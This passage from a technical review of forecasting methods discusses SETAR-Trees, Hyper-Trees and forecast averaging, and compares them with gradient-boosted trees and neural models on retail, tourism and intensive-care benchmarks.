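$$F=\frac{(\text{SSE}_{\text{node}}-\text{SSE}_{\text{split}})/(L+1)}{\text{SSE}_{\text{split}}/(N-2L-2)}$$

where SSE is the sum of squared errors, $L$ is the number of lags and $N$ the number of rows in the node. It splits only if $F$ is too large to be plausible by chance and the error falls by at least 3%. The significance threshold halves at each level, which compensates for the growing number of tests.

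Fitting regressions during the split search also lets a tree find some interactions that ordinary greedy training misses. In the earlier trading example, a single split between busy and quiet trading then gives a perfect fit, with a slope on the last move of 1 in busy periods and −1 in quiet ones. Zhang's method would miss this split because it chooses splits in the ordinary way and fits the linear functions afterwards.

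Godahewa and colleagues compared their tree with boosted trees and with a single linear regression on the lags of all series. The table gives mean MASE for six data sets without covariates:

| Data set | SETAR-Tree | LightGBM | XGBoost | CatBoost | One linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossmann | 0.522 | 1.030 | 0.796 | 0.858 | 1.333 |
| Wikipedia | 0.960 | 1.977 | 2.719 | 1.517 | 1.483 |
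| Favorita | 0.784 | 0.976 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.784 |
| M5, one department | 1.442 | 1.128 | 1.545 | 1.562 | 1.442 |
| Tourism, monthly | 1.575 | 1.769 | 1.924 | 1.877 | 1.681 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 1.559 | 2.246 | 2.094 | 2.851 | 1.654 |

The boosted trees had only the last 10 or 15 raw values as columns, with no rolling means or rescaling, and a single linear regression beat all three on four of the six data sets. Much of the SETAR-Tree's advantage therefore comes from linear functions of the lags, which work for large and small series alike, while a leaf that predicts a constant suits only one level of sales. On Favorita and M5, the SETAR-Tree never split, so it was identical to the linear regression. LightGBM's error on M5 was 22% lower than the SETAR-Tree's.

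The advantage also shrank or disappeared when the models had covariates. On Rossmann, CatBoost scored 0.449 and the SETAR-Tree 0.459. However, the covariates there included the number of customers on the day being forecast, which a shop would not know in advance. On Favorita with a weekday column, XGBoost scored 0.850 and the SETAR-Tree 1.015.

### Trees that set a forecasting model's parameters

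März and Rasul took the forecast out of the leaves altogether. In their Hyper-Trees, the trees output the coefficients of a standard time-series model, which then makes the forecast:

$$\hat y_t=\theta_1(x_t)\,y_{t-1}+\theta_2(x_t)\,y_{t-2}+\dots+\theta_p(x_t)\,y_{t-p}$$

Here $x_t$ holds the calendar, promotions and attributes of the series, but no lags. The past values enter only through the formula. Training still uses ordinary boosting. For squared error, with $e_t$ the remaining error of row $t$, the derivatives with respect to the coefficient $\theta_j$ are $g=-e_t\,y_{t-j}$ and $h=y_{t-j}^2$, so the formula for the best leaf value becomes

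$$w^*=\frac{\sum e_t\,y_{t-j}}{\sum y_{t-j}^2+\lambda}$$

This is the slope from regressing the errors on lag $j$ with a small penalty. Each boosting round grows one tree per coefficient.

Constant leaves no longer prevent the model from following a trend. With $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=-1$, the forecast after 440 and 450 is $2\times450-440=460$, and repeating the formula continues the straight line indefinitely, so the trees need to output only 2 and −1 however high the series climbs. In another version, the trees set the smoothing weights of an exponential-smoothing model, which has its own trend term.

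The formula works poorly for slow sellers. Item B sold nothing in the two days before its second Tuesday, so a version with two lags forecasts zero at any price, because both coefficients multiply zero. Item B sold 1 unit that Tuesday. März and Rasul acknowledge that such series need a different formula, and they tested their formula on M5 only after adding up its sales by store and department.

With many coefficients, a separate tree for each becomes slow. A second version, Hyper-TreeNet, has the trees output a single number per row, which fixed random weights expand and a small neural network turns into all the coefficients. The table gives WAPE in percent for models trained on all series of a data set:

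| Data set | Hyper-Tree | Hyper-TreeNet | LightGBM with lags | Better of DeepAR and TFT | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Australian retail | 6.9 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| M3, monthly | 14.7 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| M3, yearly | 20.9 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 17.4 |
| M5, store and department | 15.6 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
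| Rossmann | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| Tourism | 18.6 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 21.7 |

Hyper-TreeNet beat LightGBM on six of the seven data sets, and it matched or beat the networks trained on the same data on five. Its largest lead was on electricity, but that result is uncertain because the data set has only five series. On the M3 yearly series, which mostly follow trends, the exponential-smoothing version scored 17.1, the best of any model. On tourism, a smoothing version that assumed a regular seasonal pattern scored 22.4, worse than LightGBM. The results depend a good deal on the formula, which a person has to choose.

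März and Rasul ran all the models mostly on default settings and did not try LightGBM with a differenced or rescaled target. Differencing or rescaling the target also lets trees follow a trend, so part of the lead over LightGBM may come from omitting this step.

They then changed one part at a time on Rossmann. Using the same trees and small network to forecast sales directly, without the formula, raised the error from 9.4% to 18.9%. Replacing the trees with a network raised it from 9.4% to 11.6%. Training LightGBM first and passing its leaf numbers to a separately trained network gave 11.4%, so training both parts together produced more useful variables. Switching off linear leaves in the plain Hyper-Tree reduced its error from 8.9% to 8.7%, as one would expect if the formula already handles values outside the training range.

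Replacing the changing coefficients with their average over the forecast period raised the Hyper-Tree's error to 21.4%, which März and Rasul take as evidence that coefficients should vary over time. This test is harder to interpret than the others because promotions and weekdays affect the forecast only through the coefficients, so averaging the coefficients also removes most of the promotion and weekday information.

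### Combining finished forecasts

The simplest hybrid leaves both models alone and averages their forecasts. For squared error, Fracarolli and Riezler give an exact formula for the result. If the weights $w_m$ sum to 1 and $\bar y$ is the weighted average of the forecasts $\hat y^{(m)}$, then

$$(\bar y-y)^2=\sum_m w_m\left(\hat y^{(m)}-y\right)^2-\sum_m w_m\left(\hat y^{(m)}-\bar y\right)^2$$

When two models' forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the result equals the models' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose item A sells 6 units, the trees forecast 5 and the network forecasts 8. The squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Both forecasts lie 1.5 from their mean of 6.5, so the disagreement is 2.25 and the combined squared error is 0.25. If the forecasts had been 8 and 9, both would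 have been too high, and averaging would have removed only 0.25 from an average squared error of 6.5.

Averaging models' forecasts never gives a larger error than the models' average error, but it can give a larger error than the best model. If two models' errors average zero, some weighted average beats the better model whenever the correlation between their errors is lower than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. Li and colleagues' network had an 8% higher error than XGBoost on 3,000 series, which makes the ratio 0.93. Some weighted average of the two would therefore have beaten XGBoost if their errors had a correlation below 0.93, even though adding the network's vector as columns did not help.

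The weights matter most when the combined models differ in accuracy. In the retail study by Iyer and Dabbeeru, LightGBM and the neural model were about equally good on familiar items, and a plain average usually did best. In intensive care, LightGBM was clearly ahead of most of the other 14 models. Weighting all 15 equally gave errors between 0.8% lower and 2.3% higher than LightGBM's alone, and only weights fitted for each variable produced the gain of 2.9% to 5.9% reported earlier. Fitted weights need a constraint, such as staying positive and summing to 1. Before LightGBM was added, unconstrained weights made the combination 1.8% worse than the best single model on one database.

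A gain from combining models shows that they make different mistakes, but not that one has learned a better representation. In one database, a rule that repeats the last value received the largest weight, 0.29, for lactate, a rarely recorded blood test. For noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, that rule also received the largest weight, and a forecast of the overall average received 0.09. Neither rule uses learned features. Models can also make different mistakes because they differ in loss function, length of history or ability to extrapolate.

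Combining the 14 different models gave 4% to 14% lower error than combining four copies of one network, so variety among models helped beyond averaging out random noise. But the models differed in many ways at once, and Fracarolli and Riezler found that random groups of four to six gave about nine tenths of the full gain.

A sharper test would pair LightGBM separately with a second tree model, a linear model, and a neural forecaster, all three of similar accuracy. If the neural forecaster helped most, a learned representation would be a more plausible explanation, though smoother forecasts could also explain the gain. A lack of gain would be just as ambiguous, because the network might have learned exactly what the engineered columns already contain. Combining forecasts also misses one possible benefit of learned variables. Trees that receive the network's vector as columns can use a pattern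 in the history to predict how strongly a price cut will work, but a stack cannot, because it adds forecasts with fixed weights.
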